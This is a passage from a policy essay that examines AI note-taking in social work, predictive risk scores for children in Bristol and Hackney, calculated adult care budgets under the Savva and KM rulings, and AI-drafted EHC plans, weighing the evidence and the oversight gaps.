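Most of the figures that ministers and suppliers quote come from short pilots. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), 19 social workers and one support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and July 2024. The average time to write up a Care Act assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half. The average length of a conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35, which the government later rounded down to half an hour. Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care* explains that the council evaluated the pilot itself, using baseline studies and staff surveys.

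Together, the two reductions save three hours and 25 minutes per assessment. More than a quarter of that saving comes from the shorter conversations, which may have left the council with less evidence. Use during the pilot was also quite light, at about nine meetings per member of staff over up to four months.

Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a trial with 20 staff in children's social care and its business support service. Practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week and business support staff five. Staff submitted assessments and reports 65 per cent faster, and weekly administrative time fell by 46 per cent. Of the participants, 95 per cent, or 19 people, wanted to keep the tool. The council does not explain how it measured the other figures.

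Neither council's account mentions a comparison with similar staff working without the tool over the same months, so a quieter period or simpler cases could explain part of the gain. Pilots may also attract the keenest staff. Solihull's had 20 volunteers, according to CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*. Dumfries and Galloway has trained 1,100 staff, but use is optional and only about 300 use the tool regularly, so their results may not apply to the other 800.

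The bigger problem is that poor checking looks better than careful checking in a pilot that measures only time saved. A social worker who skims each draft for two minutes saves more time than one who reads it line by line.

One outside evaluation exists, though Beam commissioned it. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, a national AI research body, studied 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden in 2024, and that staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5. The researchers interviewed 11 of the staff and analysed data about more than 900 recordings (Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* calls this "meta-data"). Such data can show how staff used the tool, but not whether the notes were right. In the interviews, staff complained that the notes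 contained assumptions about people's needs and details that nobody had discussed.

The pilots also don't show who benefits from the time saved. In a British Association of Social Workers survey cited by Research in Practice, social workers worked an average of 45 hours a week, spending 29 on computer work and paperwork and 11 seeing children and families. Saving 11 hours could double the time with families or reduce the week to 34 hours. Research in Practice thinks shorter weeks are more likely, and tired staff have a strong claim to them. But managers may want to use the time differently, and some in the Ada Lovelace study set targets for how many people each social worker should see now that the tool was available. In one council that had bought the tool to clear a backlog, staff got through more cases but worked the same long hours and had the same hurried conversations.

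Morgan refused to use the saving to raise caseloads. Before the pilot, his staff were working nine unpaid hours a week, and in the pilot they saved up to nine hours. After a full year of use, he intends to repeat the original study of how they spend their time, which should be more informative than a twelve-week trial.

### Whether drafting is part of judgement

The ICO's view that meeting summaries usually fall outside the rules on automated decisions is reasonable for the summary on its own, but that summary may be most of what the manager deciding on Margaret's support knows about her. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who is barred from working with children, has gone further in using AI summaries. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the Service's caseworkers now read an AI summary of the evidence first,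 and that nobody has published how often the summaries are right.

Morgan states most plainly the view that drafting is clerical, calling the tool "a Dictaphone and a typist". Social workers used to hand tapes to a typing pool, and nobody thought the typists were practising social work. He says the council collects the same information for the same purposes as before, and does not ask the tool to analyse it. Research in Practice similarly distinguishes the "overheads" of social work, which include much of its recording, from its function, which is relationships, direct help and decisions, but accepts that the two overlap.

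This side can also point out that the old records were often poor. Morgan admits that his notes became shorter and less informative as he got busier. People receiving care told Nesta that much had been missing from notes about them. A tool that keeps a child's exact words may serve that child better than a short note typed late in the evening.

Practitioners can also think a case through aloud instead of at a keyboard. A social worker with ADHD and dyslexia told the Turing researchers that she records herself explaining, for 20 minutes, what the person said and what she makes of it. Magic Notes then puts this in order, after she has done the reasoning.

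The typist comparison fails, however, once the tool chooses what to include. A typist who left out the hot lunch and added "unable to manage nutrition" would not have been doing clerical work. One of the Turing interviewees refused to paste in a full summary because the tool "was almost making professional judgements". Research in Practice notes that guidance calls for concise, analytical records, while real case notes tend to be long and descriptive. Deciding which facts matter is therefore one of the skills of good recording, and a summarising tool takes it over. The Open University is also concerned that generative AI tends to standardise and simplify knowledge. If every assessment in a council uses the same template and phrasing, a manager may find it harder to notice what is unusual about Margaret.

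A further argument against the clerical view is that checking a draft is a different mental task from writing one. A practitioner writing from scratch has to recall what she learned at the visit, whereas one checking a finished draft is more likely to look for errors and may not notice what is missing. This is plausible and fits the concern that practitioners work out what they think by writing, but councils' pilots have not tested it.

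The two sides are partly describing different uses of the same product. When a social worker dictates her conclusions and the tool tidies them up, its drafting is close to typing. When the tool works from the audio of the visit and produces the first account of what the person needs, it has done some of the assessing. The second use saves the most time, so councils have a financial reason to describe it as tidying up. Councils could let the tool draft the account of what people said, but require the practitioner to write or dictate the analysis before she sees any suggested conclusions. This would keep most of the benefit.

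### Consent to recording

Councils usually ask before they record. In Newcastle, staff get verbal consent. If anyone objects, they stop, delete the recording and go back to pen and paper, with no effect on the person's care. Dumfries and Galloway lets people choose whether to be recorded in their homes, but at meetings in its offices it only tells them that it is recording, because it relies on its public task as the legal basis for doing so.

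Morgan and the social workers Bruff's team interviewed say that few people refuse consent. People may agree out of trust, but also because of who is asking. Morgan has had refusals from parents and carers rather than children, and suspects that children agree because of the imbalance of power. Some children dislike a recording device because it reminds them of a police interview. Consent also means little in a crisis, or when someone cannot follow the explanation. Margaret's memory is one of the reasons for the visit, so her nod at the phone on the table may not amount to meaningful consent. Some adult social workers told the institute that they would not use the tools with a person who has paranoia or schizophrenia.

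AI may still be used to write the record of a person who refuses to be recorded. Some social workers respond to a refusal by dictating their notes into the tool in the car afterwards, and Beam itself suggests dictation where recording is inappropriate. The tool then processes details of the person's health and family circumstances, though not their voice. A council that promises pen and paper should keep those notes out of the tool, or explain that refusing only stops the conversation from being recorded.

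People's approval of AI note-taking tools depends heavily on whether the practitioner checks the output. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) distinguish several attitudes to these tools, from enthusiasm to outright resistance. Meers told the CELCIS audience about an experiment in which English carers read about a needs assessment where the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of checking. Ratings of fairness dropped sharply in the last version. With checking, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information, but lower on privacy and on being treated as a person. The carers were judging a scenario and could not tell how long the social worker had spent checking.

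### What the person recorded can correct

Under the UK GDPR, Margaret can ask for a copy of the data the council holds about her and have factual errors corrected. Proving an error is much easier while the recording exists. Camden's supplier deletes recordings after one month, while Dumfries and Galloway allows them to be kept for up to 90 days and Newcastle for up to 120. A child's assessment can take 45 working days, or about nine weeks, so under a one-month rule the recording of the first visit could be deleted weeks before the family sees the finished assessment.

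Lefley considers this potentially "a fatal flaw". Suppose a council tells the family court that a mother spoke of suicide, and she denies it. Without the audio, the judge has to choose between her memory and a record that software drafted. Lefley also worries that a parent who did say it can blame the software, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise. She notes that police and prosecutors have already recognised the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it in criminal cases.

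Keeping every recording is also risky, because a recording contains whatever anyone said in the room, including things that no social worker would have written down, and a leak could be devastating. Some public participants in Nesta's sessions liked the 30-day deletion that Beam described to them, while others wanted recordings kept longer as possible evidence. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to settle the standard together, and has not proposed a fixed period. In the meantime, a council could reasonably keep each recording until the person has seen the draft and had time to dispute it.

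Parents may make their own recordings without waiting for an agreed standard. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that the Family Justice Council, an advisory body, has issued guidance suggesting that agencies develop policies for open recording. If a council deletes its audio after a month and a parent has secretly kept her own, hers will be the only recording left.

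The easiest check is to show the draft to the person it describes. People receiving care told Nesta that they wanted to review the summaries, and Beam is exploring a secure website where residents could read their notes. Councils could also send drafts by post. If Margaret received hers within a fortnight, her daughter could tell the council about the hot lunch while the recording still existed to confirm it.

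## Risk scores and calculated care budgets

Families can correct a draft assessment that the council shows them, but many never learn that the council has given them a risk score. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* reported that the council did not tell people it was using their data when it tested the software. Adults who need care are more likely to see their figure because it is an indicative budget, a sum of money that the council calculates from their assessment. Councils describe both figures as guides that professionals may depart from.

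### How Bristol scored children

Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database in 2016. It holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). In *Predictive analytics*, the national inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA) counted 35 datasets about children in the database, from sources including schools, housing services and the police.

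*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, by Wilding and Burgess, gives the fullest account of the scores. The first model estimated the risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have been sexually abused, and the model searched for children with similar characteristics. Persistent absence from school or a mental health concern raised a child's score. The model also analysed whether a child had links to likely perpetrators or to other vulnerable people. A second model, for criminal exploitation, followed in 2019. Its data included rent arrears and free school meals, although researchers who reviewed Bristol's work in 2018 had already warned that the variables in use could be proxies for poverty.

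Staff saw a score from 1 to 100 beside extracts from the family's files. The Bristol Cable (2021) reported that about 450 staff had access to the database and that the sexual exploitation model had flagged around 450 children.

### When a score decides whose case gets read

The Bristol Cable reports that social workers used risk scores to prioritise which children needed support. Christine Townsend, who chairs Bristol's children's committee, says that analytics have "never replaced professional human judgement". Even if professionals used their own judgement in every case they opened, the scores could still have determined which cases they opened.

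One member of staff told reviewers in 2023 about working through a list of 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking details. A child ranked 31st may get no decision at all, like a carer whom Hertfordshire's software misses. Another worker said that the system did not pick up some girls who were being criminally exploited, and that "we don't talk about them cause they don't fit". If staff use a list to set a meeting's agenda, the score determines the outcome for everyone below the cut-off, at least until someone raises their case by another route.

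If the council would have looked at a family anyway, a risk score merely informs its decision. Ranking families by score goes further, and may itself be a significant decision under the ICO's draft guidance.

### The 2020 trial in four English councils

The best public test of such models in England came from What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body that built its own with data from four councils. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study, which first appeared in September 2020. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict. All eight were about whether a case would escalate after a point at which a social worker had to decide what to do. One was whether a child would enter care within a year of an assessment. Another was whether a family that had finished early help, meaning support below the statutory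 thresholds, would be referred to statutory services within 12 months.

The councils supplied three to seven years of records. Some models also used the text of social workers' reports. The researchers tested the models on cases that were left out of the training data but whose outcomes were already known.

Before starting, the team set a pass mark of 0.65 for "average precision". Precision is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome, and average precision summarises it across cut-offs from strict to loose. A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of all children who have the outcome, which here was between 0.02 and 0.17. None of the 24 models reached 0.65, a score the researchers considered too low for real use.

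On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Adding text improved some predictions and worsened others. For seven of the eight outcomes, between 2 and 7 per cent of children were affected, so 5 per cent is a reasonable figure for an example. Applied to 10,000 children, the average rates give:

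| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case escalates | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Case does not escalate | 150 | 9,350 | 9,500 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The model correctly flags 100 children, wrongly flags 150, and misses 400. A social worker who treated the absence of a flag as reassurance would be wrong about 400 of the 500 children the model should have flagged.

These figures also show why a council should distrust a single accuracy percentage. The model classifies 9,450 of the 10,000 children correctly, or 94.5 per cent. A model that never flagged anyone would be correct for 95 per cent. Community Care quotes a Somerset Council report that gave an algorithm for spotting recurring cases "a success rate of 95%". Readers cannot judge that rate without knowing how Somerset defined success and how common recurring cases were.

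The models did better than chance. A council that picked 250 of these children at random would expect to find 12 or 13 whose cases escalated, compared with 100 using the model. That is a real gain for a service that can visit only 250 families, provided it also has other ways of finding them.

The models also predicted whether a council would decide on a child protection plan, which is not quite the same as predicting harm. Even with better software, a child whose abuse nobody noticed would count as safe in the data, and a family that was in serious trouble but got help in time would count as a false alarm.

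### What happened in Hackney and Bristol

The company Xantura supplied Hackney's Early Help Profiling System, which London Councils' *Venture Spotlight* promoted as a way to identify the children most at risk of neglect or abuse by combining data from several agencies. Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) reported that the council paid more than £360,000, of which £91,400 came from a London innovation programme. During the trial, the alerts ran alongside normal work and did not prompt action by children's services. This was a sensible way to test a model, but outsiders could not assess the predictive indicators because the council kept them secret.

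Hackney dropped the system in 2019 because it had not "realise[d] the expected benefits". Seventeen per cent of the system's alerts were about families on benefits. As in the *Bridges* case, that figure alone can't show whether the system was biased.

Bristol's models stayed in use for years. According to Gary Davies, who ran the project, most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers or family workers, so staff learned little new from the scores. The police then wanted to score children in all five council areas the force covers, but the other councils' data-sharing agreements stalled and the police continued with only their own data. The model no longer had the school and family information it had relied on, and Wilding and Burgess quote an email in which a staff member complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars.

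Bristol's staff called the exploitation models "not fit for operational use", and the council had stopped using them by June 2023. The non-profit Social Finance, which reviewed the project that year, could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to hold a record of why they stopped.

Human oversight partly worked here, because people who knew the children saw that the scores were wrong. But the worker with the 30 names had more or less given up checking them by then. Davies says the scores did little harm because staff "didn't understand it and they didn't value it". Debbie Watson of the University of Bristol, who has studied the project since 2022, believes the models seriously affected some young people. Without records, neither can prove their view, and a family harmed by the scores has almost no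 way of finding out.

### Why public bodies cancel these systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, found 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled, including ten in the UK and five in child protection. The most common factor, in 31 cases, was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. Civil society criticism or protest played a part in 26 cases, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Only 13 involved a government's own concern about privacy, fairness or bias. Many cases had several causes, so the numbers overlap.

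Thirty-two of the 61 systems were in policing and law and more than half were in North America, so the totals are only a loose guide to English councils. The researchers also relied on experts and public documents, so they probably missed systems that councils dropped quietly. Hackney fits the pattern, since an official linked its problems to limits in the data. Bristol also fits, but its case came too late for the study.

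Half of the 61 systems were already in use when they were stopped. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned to score families on 44 indicators, including divorce and missed dental appointments, but the government shelved the plan in 2018, before the system was used, after public criticism and an unrelated data leak. Redden and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new system explain publicly how it deals with earlier failures.

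### The case for scores

Davies makes a good argument for combining data. A school may know that a child is missing more lessons, and the police may know that she has just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time. Either fact alone might not prompt a visit, but the two together could. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025) supports the technical part of his argument, finding that linking varied datasets can improve predictions in social care. Bristol's experience after the police lost the council's data also supports it.

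However, this is mainly an argument for sharing facts, which a council can do without a risk score. Social Finance found that the Bristol database could lead to "timelier responses" but called the risk models its "weakest element". According to Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol*, the council now automatically emails the lead professional about events such as a missing person report. Social workers can check whether such an event happened in a way that they can't check a risk score.

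One argument for risk scores is that they would make decisions more consistent. The UK government's *Social Worker Decision Making* found that when teams had higher caseloads, a smaller share of cases went on to further action in two of the councils studied, and a larger share in a third. A model would give a child the same score in a busy week as in a quiet one. But it would have been trained on decisions made in both, so it may apply old inconsistencies more evenly without correcting them.

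Risk scores are easiest to defend when they are used to offer families early help, because a mistaken offer of parenting support does far less damage than a mistaken child protection enquiry. The Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS), which represents directors in England, thought the idea worth exploring for this purpose in *Comment research on machine learning in children’s social care*. It also noted that the 2020 trial had not tried to show whether such tools could ever work. Social workers were less enthusiastic. Of 129 polled for the trial, 26 per cent backed a tool to identify families for early help, the most popular use, and 34 per cent wanted no predictive tools at all.

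A wrong flag can be harmful, depending on its content and who sees it. Safeguarding leads in Bristol schools could see the exploitation scores through an app, and a teacher might treat a child differently after seeing one. Amy Newcombe, who works with exploited young people in the city, worries about the opposite error, that a child with "good" data will struggle unnoticed while meetings are spent on other children. On the evidence so far, a council could justify using a tested score to offer extra help, but not to close a case or to decide who gets no attention.

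### Predictive tools in 2025 and 2026

Councils still use predictive analytics. *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare*, a January 2026 briefing, says that authorities increasingly see it as a way to target limited resources. Bristol City Council says that it now uses predictive analytics only to find young people at risk of being out of education, employment or training after they leave school. The council says the model uses education data and the Think Family Database, and is trained on data about teenagers who were out of all three for at least six months. This outcome is easier to observe than exploitation, and the council is likely to respond by offering help.

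The UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) has chapters on data quality, bias, testing and oversight for councils that build their own tools in children's social care. It came out after Bristol switched off its exploitation models.

Central government is now considering predictive tools too. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced plans to use machine learning to identify children for early intervention. Jake Richards, the minister responsible, told Parliament on 2 March that he could not yet name the datasets it would use (Richards (2026), in *Crime Prevention*). The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026), published the same day, set up a panel for England and Wales to suggest and review proposals. The panel is advisory and Richards chairs it, so it offers expertise more than independent control.

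At its first meeting, in late June, the panel raised several of the problems Bristol had faced. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) reports concern that the language of risk could itself help criminalise children, and that those aged 11 to 15 change too fast for old data to predict much. Members wanted models that families could understand, and asked whether services would have the capacity to act on the models' results. The ministry promised to respond at the next meeting, due in autumn 2026.

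### How points become pounds

Margaret's indicative budget came from a resource allocation system, an older, points-based form of calculated judgement that adult care has used for many years. The council sets how many pounds each point is worth based on what it has spent on other people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Margaret scores eight points for safety at home, six for meals, four for washing and two for getting out. The council's packages for people with about 20 points have cost an average of £190 a week, or £9.50 a point, so her indicative budget is £190. Her social worker then works out that she needs a 45-minute visit every day at £24 an hour, which costs £126 a week, and two sessions a week at a day centre at £45 each. The total is £216, which is £26 more than her indicative budget.

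The arithmetic is correct, but an average is too low for people whose needs cost more than is usual for their points, and too high for those whose needs cost less. The council's response to the £26 is therefore what matters.

### What the courts required in Savva and KM

In *R (Savva) v Kensington and Chelsea* (2010), the Court of Appeal allowed councils to use a system that calculates care budgets as a starting point. But once a council has decided that someone's needs are eligible, it has an "absolute duty" to provide services that meet them or a budget large enough to buy those services. Kensington and Chelsea also had to explain how it had reached Mrs Savva's budget, though a short list of the services, the hours and the assumed hourly cost would have been enough.

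The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012) set out the reasoning in four steps. KM was a 26-year-old man, born without eyes, who had several other disabilities and played the piano, clarinet and drums. The council had to ask:

1. What are his needs?
2. Is it necessary for the council to arrange services to meet them?
3. Which services, and how much of each?
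4. What would those services reasonably cost?

Under the law at the time, a council could consider its own finances at the second step. At the third and fourth steps, it could choose a cheaper service only if it met the need. The Care Act has since replaced this law for adults in England and set national eligibility criteria, but it still requires a personal budget to reflect the cost of meeting the person's needs.

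Cambridgeshire's system could set budgets only up to about £61,000 a year, and a second formula, the "upper banding calculator", raised KM's budget to £84,678. He asked for £120,000, and an independent expert had put the cost at £157,000. The Supreme Court upheld the council's figure. It accepted that the council had presented its reasoning badly, but found that later explanations had made it clear enough. Mental Health Law Online's *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire CC [2011] EWCA Civ 682* records the Court of Appeal's earlier view that the law requires a rational link between needs and money, not an exact mathematical one.

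KM lost, but Lord Wilson treated the calculated budget as a starting point. The council must then cost the person's services in reasonable detail and judge whether that budget is too high, too low or about right. Disability Rights UK's *Councils told to do their sums properly* (2012) welcomed the ruling because it meant that councils had to be transparent and could not rely on the system alone.

### Whether an indicative budget can change

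KM's budget rose nearly £24,000 above the first figure, though a second formula produced the increase. Most people are in a weaker position than KM. Disability Rights UK said that many disabled people found it difficult to challenge decisions because they couldn't see how the council had reached them. People who receive only the total can say that it feels too low, but they need the list of visits and hourly rates to show that, for example, a day centre is missing.

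Pressure inside a council can also discourage staff from changing the figure. If Margaret's social worker accepts £190, her manager may sign the plan that afternoon. If she asks for £216, she may have to write a justification and wait for a funding panel. The budget can officially be changed, but the extra work gives a tired social worker a reason to accept the lower sum. A council could check for this by publishing how often final budgets differ from indicative ones, in which direction and by how much. If almost none differ, staff are probably fitting care to the budget, because averages can't be right for nearly everyone.

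The order in which staff see the figures may also matter. A social worker who lists and costs Margaret's visits before the screen shows £190 will notice the £26 gap. One who sees the £190 first may plan one day-centre session instead of two, so the file will show no gap.

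## AI in education decisions: support plans and exam grades

An EHC plan describes a child's needs and support in words, unlike Margaret's indicative budget, which estimates the cost of meeting her needs. The council has a legal duty to provide the special educational support described in the plan. Councils are trying AI tools that draft these plans, so the tools can change what a child is entitled to even though they don't produce a score or a sum of money.

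### Who decides at each step

The process of getting a support plan in England should take no more than 20 weeks from request to final plan, with some exceptions. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils, sets out most of the time limits in *Staffordshire County Council (24 016 761)*.

| Step | Who is responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an assessment | Parent, young person or school | None |
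| Decision whether to assess | Council | 6 weeks from the request |
| Advice about the child | Educational psychologist, health professional, school, social care and others | 6 weeks from the council asking |
| Decision whether to issue a plan | Council | 16 weeks from the request |
| Draft plan | Council | In time for the final plan |
| Comments and preferred school | Parent or young person | At least 15 days to reply |
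| Final plan | Council | 20 weeks from the request |
| Appeal | SEND Tribunal, an independent court for special educational needs and disability cases | After the council's decision |

By law, the psychological advice for an education, health and care (EHC) plan must come from an educational psychologist and the medical advice from a health professional, but the person who drafts the plan needs no professional qualification. The drafter is usually a case officer, who may never have met the child. Most of the professional judgement in the plan is therefore already in the reports, and whoever writes the plan has to carry that judgement over intact and notice where the reports disagree. Councils are introducing AI at this drafting step.

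According to the Department for Education's *Education, health and care plans* (2026), 718,838 children and young people had a plan in January 2026. That was 12.5 per cent more than a year earlier, the biggest annual rise since plans began in 2014. Councils received 162,702 requests during 2025 and issued 110,708 new plans. Excluding cases with a permitted exception, councils issued only 46.1 per cent of new plans within 20 weeks. New plans took 24 weeks on average, and about one in ten took more than a year.

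Councils made their first decision, whether to assess, within six weeks in 87.4 per cent of cases, so most of the delay comes later. Some of it is drafting, but some is waiting for advice, which a drafting tool can't summarise until someone has written it. David Collingwood, president of the Association of Educational Psychologists, called the shortage of psychologists and the backlog of assessments a "massive problem" in Dickens's March 2025 investigation, *Wrong names and rule-breaking*.

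Wales has individual development plans instead, Scotland has co-ordinated support plans and Northern Ireland has statements of special educational needs, each with its own process.

### One sentence of therapy, from report to plan

The case officer uploads the professionals' reports to a drafting tool, which sorts their contents into the plan's sections. A language model then turns the material into a draft for the officer to edit. Parents can appeal over section B (the child's needs), section F (the special educational provision) and section I (the school), so these sections matter most.

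Suppose a six-year-old called Amina has a speech and language disorder, and a therapist has assessed her. One invented sentence from the therapist's report might change like this:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Therapist's report | "Amina needs 30 minutes of one-to-one therapy from a speech and language therapist each week in term time, with a teaching assistant present who repeats the exercises for 15 minutes on two other days." |
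| AI draft | "Amina will have access to regular speech and language therapy, with support from school staff to practise her exercises." |
| Corrected plan | "A qualified speech and language therapist will give Amina 30 minutes of one-to-one therapy every week in term time. A teaching assistant will attend each session and repeat the exercises with her for 15 minutes on two other days each week." |

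The therapist recommended 19 hours of therapy over a 38-week school year, but the draft promises no particular amount. An officer who skimmed it for errors would probably let it through, because it contains nothing false. One session a term is arguably "regular", and if Amina got only that, her parents would struggle to show that the council had broken its duty. Under the statutory code of practice, provision must be "detailed and specific" and should normally state the type, hours and frequency of support.

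Leaving a need out can be worse. If the psychologist mentions on page nine that Amina can't follow instructions in a noisy room, and the draft omits this from section B, section F will probably include no support for it. Her parents have at least 15 days to notice the omission. After that, they can appeal or wait for the annual review. Councils completed only 56.8 per cent of the 597,000 reviews due in 2025, so a mistake in the first plan could easily last for years.

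An AI draft can also hide disagreement between professionals. If the therapist recommends one-to-one work and the psychologist a small group, a model may write "one-to-one or small group support", which leaves the disagreement unresolved and doesn't show that there was one. Imosphere's *Choosing AI for EHCP work?* (2026) warns of this fault in general-purpose models. Imosphere has an interest in making this claim because it sells a specialist alternative, but a council can easily test it by giving a tool two reports known to conflict.

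Case officers can check these drafts better than Margaret's social worker can check a summary of a conversation, because all the professional evidence is in writing. An officer who starts from the draft and looks up each sentence will catch invented statements but can miss that the noisy room was left out. An officer who starts from the reports and looks for each recommendation in the draft would catch both that omission and the lost 30 minutes, but this would take up much of the time the tool saved.

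Plans were often bad before councils used AI to write them. Dickens reports that consultants reviewed nearly 400 plans from 20 schools and trusts, and found that more than 90 per cent did not comply with the code. In one batch of about 140, only five plans described more than half of the support in quantifiable terms. One plan offered a girl "1:1 or small group support", vague wording that a language model might also produce. Others carried the wrong child's name, apparently because someone had copied text from another plan. These plans were not a random sample, but Ofsted inspectors have also repeatedly criticised the quality of plans.

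Given this history, councils should test the tools by comparing drafts with the professionals' reports rather than with their existing plans. A draft that matches the existing plans may only be as vague as they are.

Andre Imich, a former adviser to the Department for Education, told Dickens that too much detail in a plan can restrict schools and isn't always best for the child. That is a fair argument for flexible wording where the therapist has recommended flexibility, but it doesn't justify software, or a tired officer, removing hours that the therapist specified.

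### What the council trials have found

Councils' interest in using AI for EHC plans predates the current tools. In 2018–19 Ealing, Staffordshire and Suffolk received £99,000 from central government to explore it. *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans*, a note by two barristers (de Coverley and Hirschmann, 2025), quotes the project's forecast savings of about 25 per cent, or more than £60 million a year nationally. The project's own report, Local Digital's *Education Health Care Plan Final Project Report* (2020), also recorded that parents felt disconnected from the process, and faster drafting wouldn't obviously change that.

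Stoke-on-Trent appears to have the most impressive recent result, but the AI tool seems unlikely to have caused most of the improvement. BBC News' *AI speeding up special educational needs reports* said in May 2025 that the council had issued 43 per cent of plans on time in 2023–24, and that the provisional figure for April was 83 per cent. The council had also recruited more educational psychologists, changed how it handled applications and tried to reduce demand through earlier help. Four months later, Stoke-on-Trent City Council's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance SEND Services in Stoke-on-Trent* (2025) still called the AI work an "early-stage pilot".

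Stoke's method of checking is more encouraging than its figures. Delyth Mathieson, an assistant director, told councillors that a case worker who knew the children checked each report for misunderstandings by the AI. This is close to the check that would have saved Amina's 30 minutes, if case workers keep doing it when the pilot ends and the workload returns.

Somerset Council was still testing its "Digital Assistant" in October 2025, when its factsheet *Improving Education, Health and Care Plan processes* reported that the average wait for a plan had reached 32 weeks. The council promised that the tool would never "dictate the level of Educational Provision", and that officers would review, edit and approve every draft before families saw it. By May 2026, the council's *Education, Health and Care Plan Digital Assistant AI Tool* described the testing as extensive but gave no results.

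Somerset calls the tool's work purely administrative, which is right if the tool copies "30 minutes every week" into section F of the draft. But if it writes "regular" instead and nobody corrects the wording, the change lowers the level of provision without anyone having decided to lower it.

Islington is trialling EHCP Plus, a commercial product from Agilisys. Islington Council's *EHCP Plus privacy notice* says that the tool uses health and ethnicity data but makes no automated decisions, and that a professional will always "review, verify, and validate" its drafts. During the trial, staff delete personal data from the tool once they have drafted the plan. This protects privacy, but if the deleted data includes the AI's first draft, nobody can later see what the professional changed.

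Suppliers' figures are no substitute for an evaluation, and those from Agilisys do not measure the quality of the plans. Agilisys (2025) advertised an average saving of 80 per cent per plan, and more than 1,000 hours in total across more than 500 children. That is roughly two hours a child, but de Coverley and Hirschmann found the company claiming more than six hours a plan. The figures may come from different periods.

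No independent evaluation of an English council's drafting tool appears to exist. The nearest evidence is American. Georgetown Law (2025) tested two services that write individualized education programs, the US counterpart of EHC plans, and found formulaic phrasing. The academic expectations also changed between prompts, often when the testers had added no academic information. If an officer's wording could change Amina's targets in the same way, two children with identical reports might get different plans. Education Week (2025) reports that the state of Georgia tells its educators not to use AI for these programs because it considers them high stakes.

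A useful trial in England would be simple enough to run. Case officers with and without the tool would write plans from the same sets of reports. Psychologists and therapists, not knowing which group wrote each plan, would then count the recommendations it lost or weakened. The trial should also record how long the officers took, including time spent checking.

### What parents, psychologists and councils want

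Councils mostly argue that AI saves time. Mathieson said that the tool lets case workers concentrate on quality instead of "a cut-and-paste exercise", and the plans with the wrong names on them lend some support to her argument. Families in Somerset told their council that they wanted a quicker and more consistent process.

De Coverley and Hirschmann, summarising a BBC report, say that Somerset's parent carer forum had concerns about how the council would share sensitive data but was willing to see how well the trial worked. *Could using AI to filter Government consultation responses lead to “algorithmic silencing”* (Tirraoro, 2026) presents one mother's concern that AI analysis of consultation responses could silence neurodivergent people. Her concern is about national policy, but an EHC plan also has a section for the views of the child and parents, and a parent who writes in an unusual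 way has the same reason to fear that an AI summary will lose what they meant.

Collingwood's complaint, which was not about AI, was that psychologists are always under pressure to write their advice more quickly. Drafting tools could add to that pressure, since a council that can draft a plan in an hour will notice the weeks it spends waiting for a report. The two barristers also expect a greater incentive to standardise the length and structure of experts' reports, partly so that AI can process them. They mention experts who already feel that shortening reports for tribunals conflicts with their duty to children with complex needs. A short, uniform report would be easier for software to summarise, but it might leave out details such as the noisy classroom.

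The barristers support careful use of the tools but doubt that AI can make all the fine judgements a plan requires. They think a public law challenge to plans produced without adequate human oversight is inevitable.

### AI-written plans for whole areas

In October 2026, Special Needs Jungle, a news and information website about special educational needs, published an investigation into the plans that councils are writing to reform their services. In *The AI-generated Local SEND Reform Plans that will dictate local SEND provision*, Keer (2026) warns of "huge hidden risks" in the plans and draws attention to target metrics in the templates.

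The government will write off 90 per cent of councils' accumulated deficits on special needs spending, at an expected cost of more than £5 billion, but only for councils whose reform plans it approves (Booth and Lucas, 2026, *Revealed*). Councils had just over three months to write the plans (Lucas and Booth, *Council SEND reform plans could dodge public scrutiny*), and school leaders complained of little meaningful engagement. A deadline that short makes it tempting to use a language model. Eight councils later confirmed that the department had deferred their plans and wanted them resubmitted in November (Lucas, 2026, *Councils told to have another go at SEND reform plans*).

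An area plan might set out how many specialist places a council will open or how many therapists it will employ. It involves no decision about Amina, and nobody needs her health records to write it, so the data protection rules on automated decisions don't apply. Her parents can't take the plan to the SEND Tribunal either. The council still has public law duties, including the equality duty, which would be harder to meet with a generic plan based on little local evidence.

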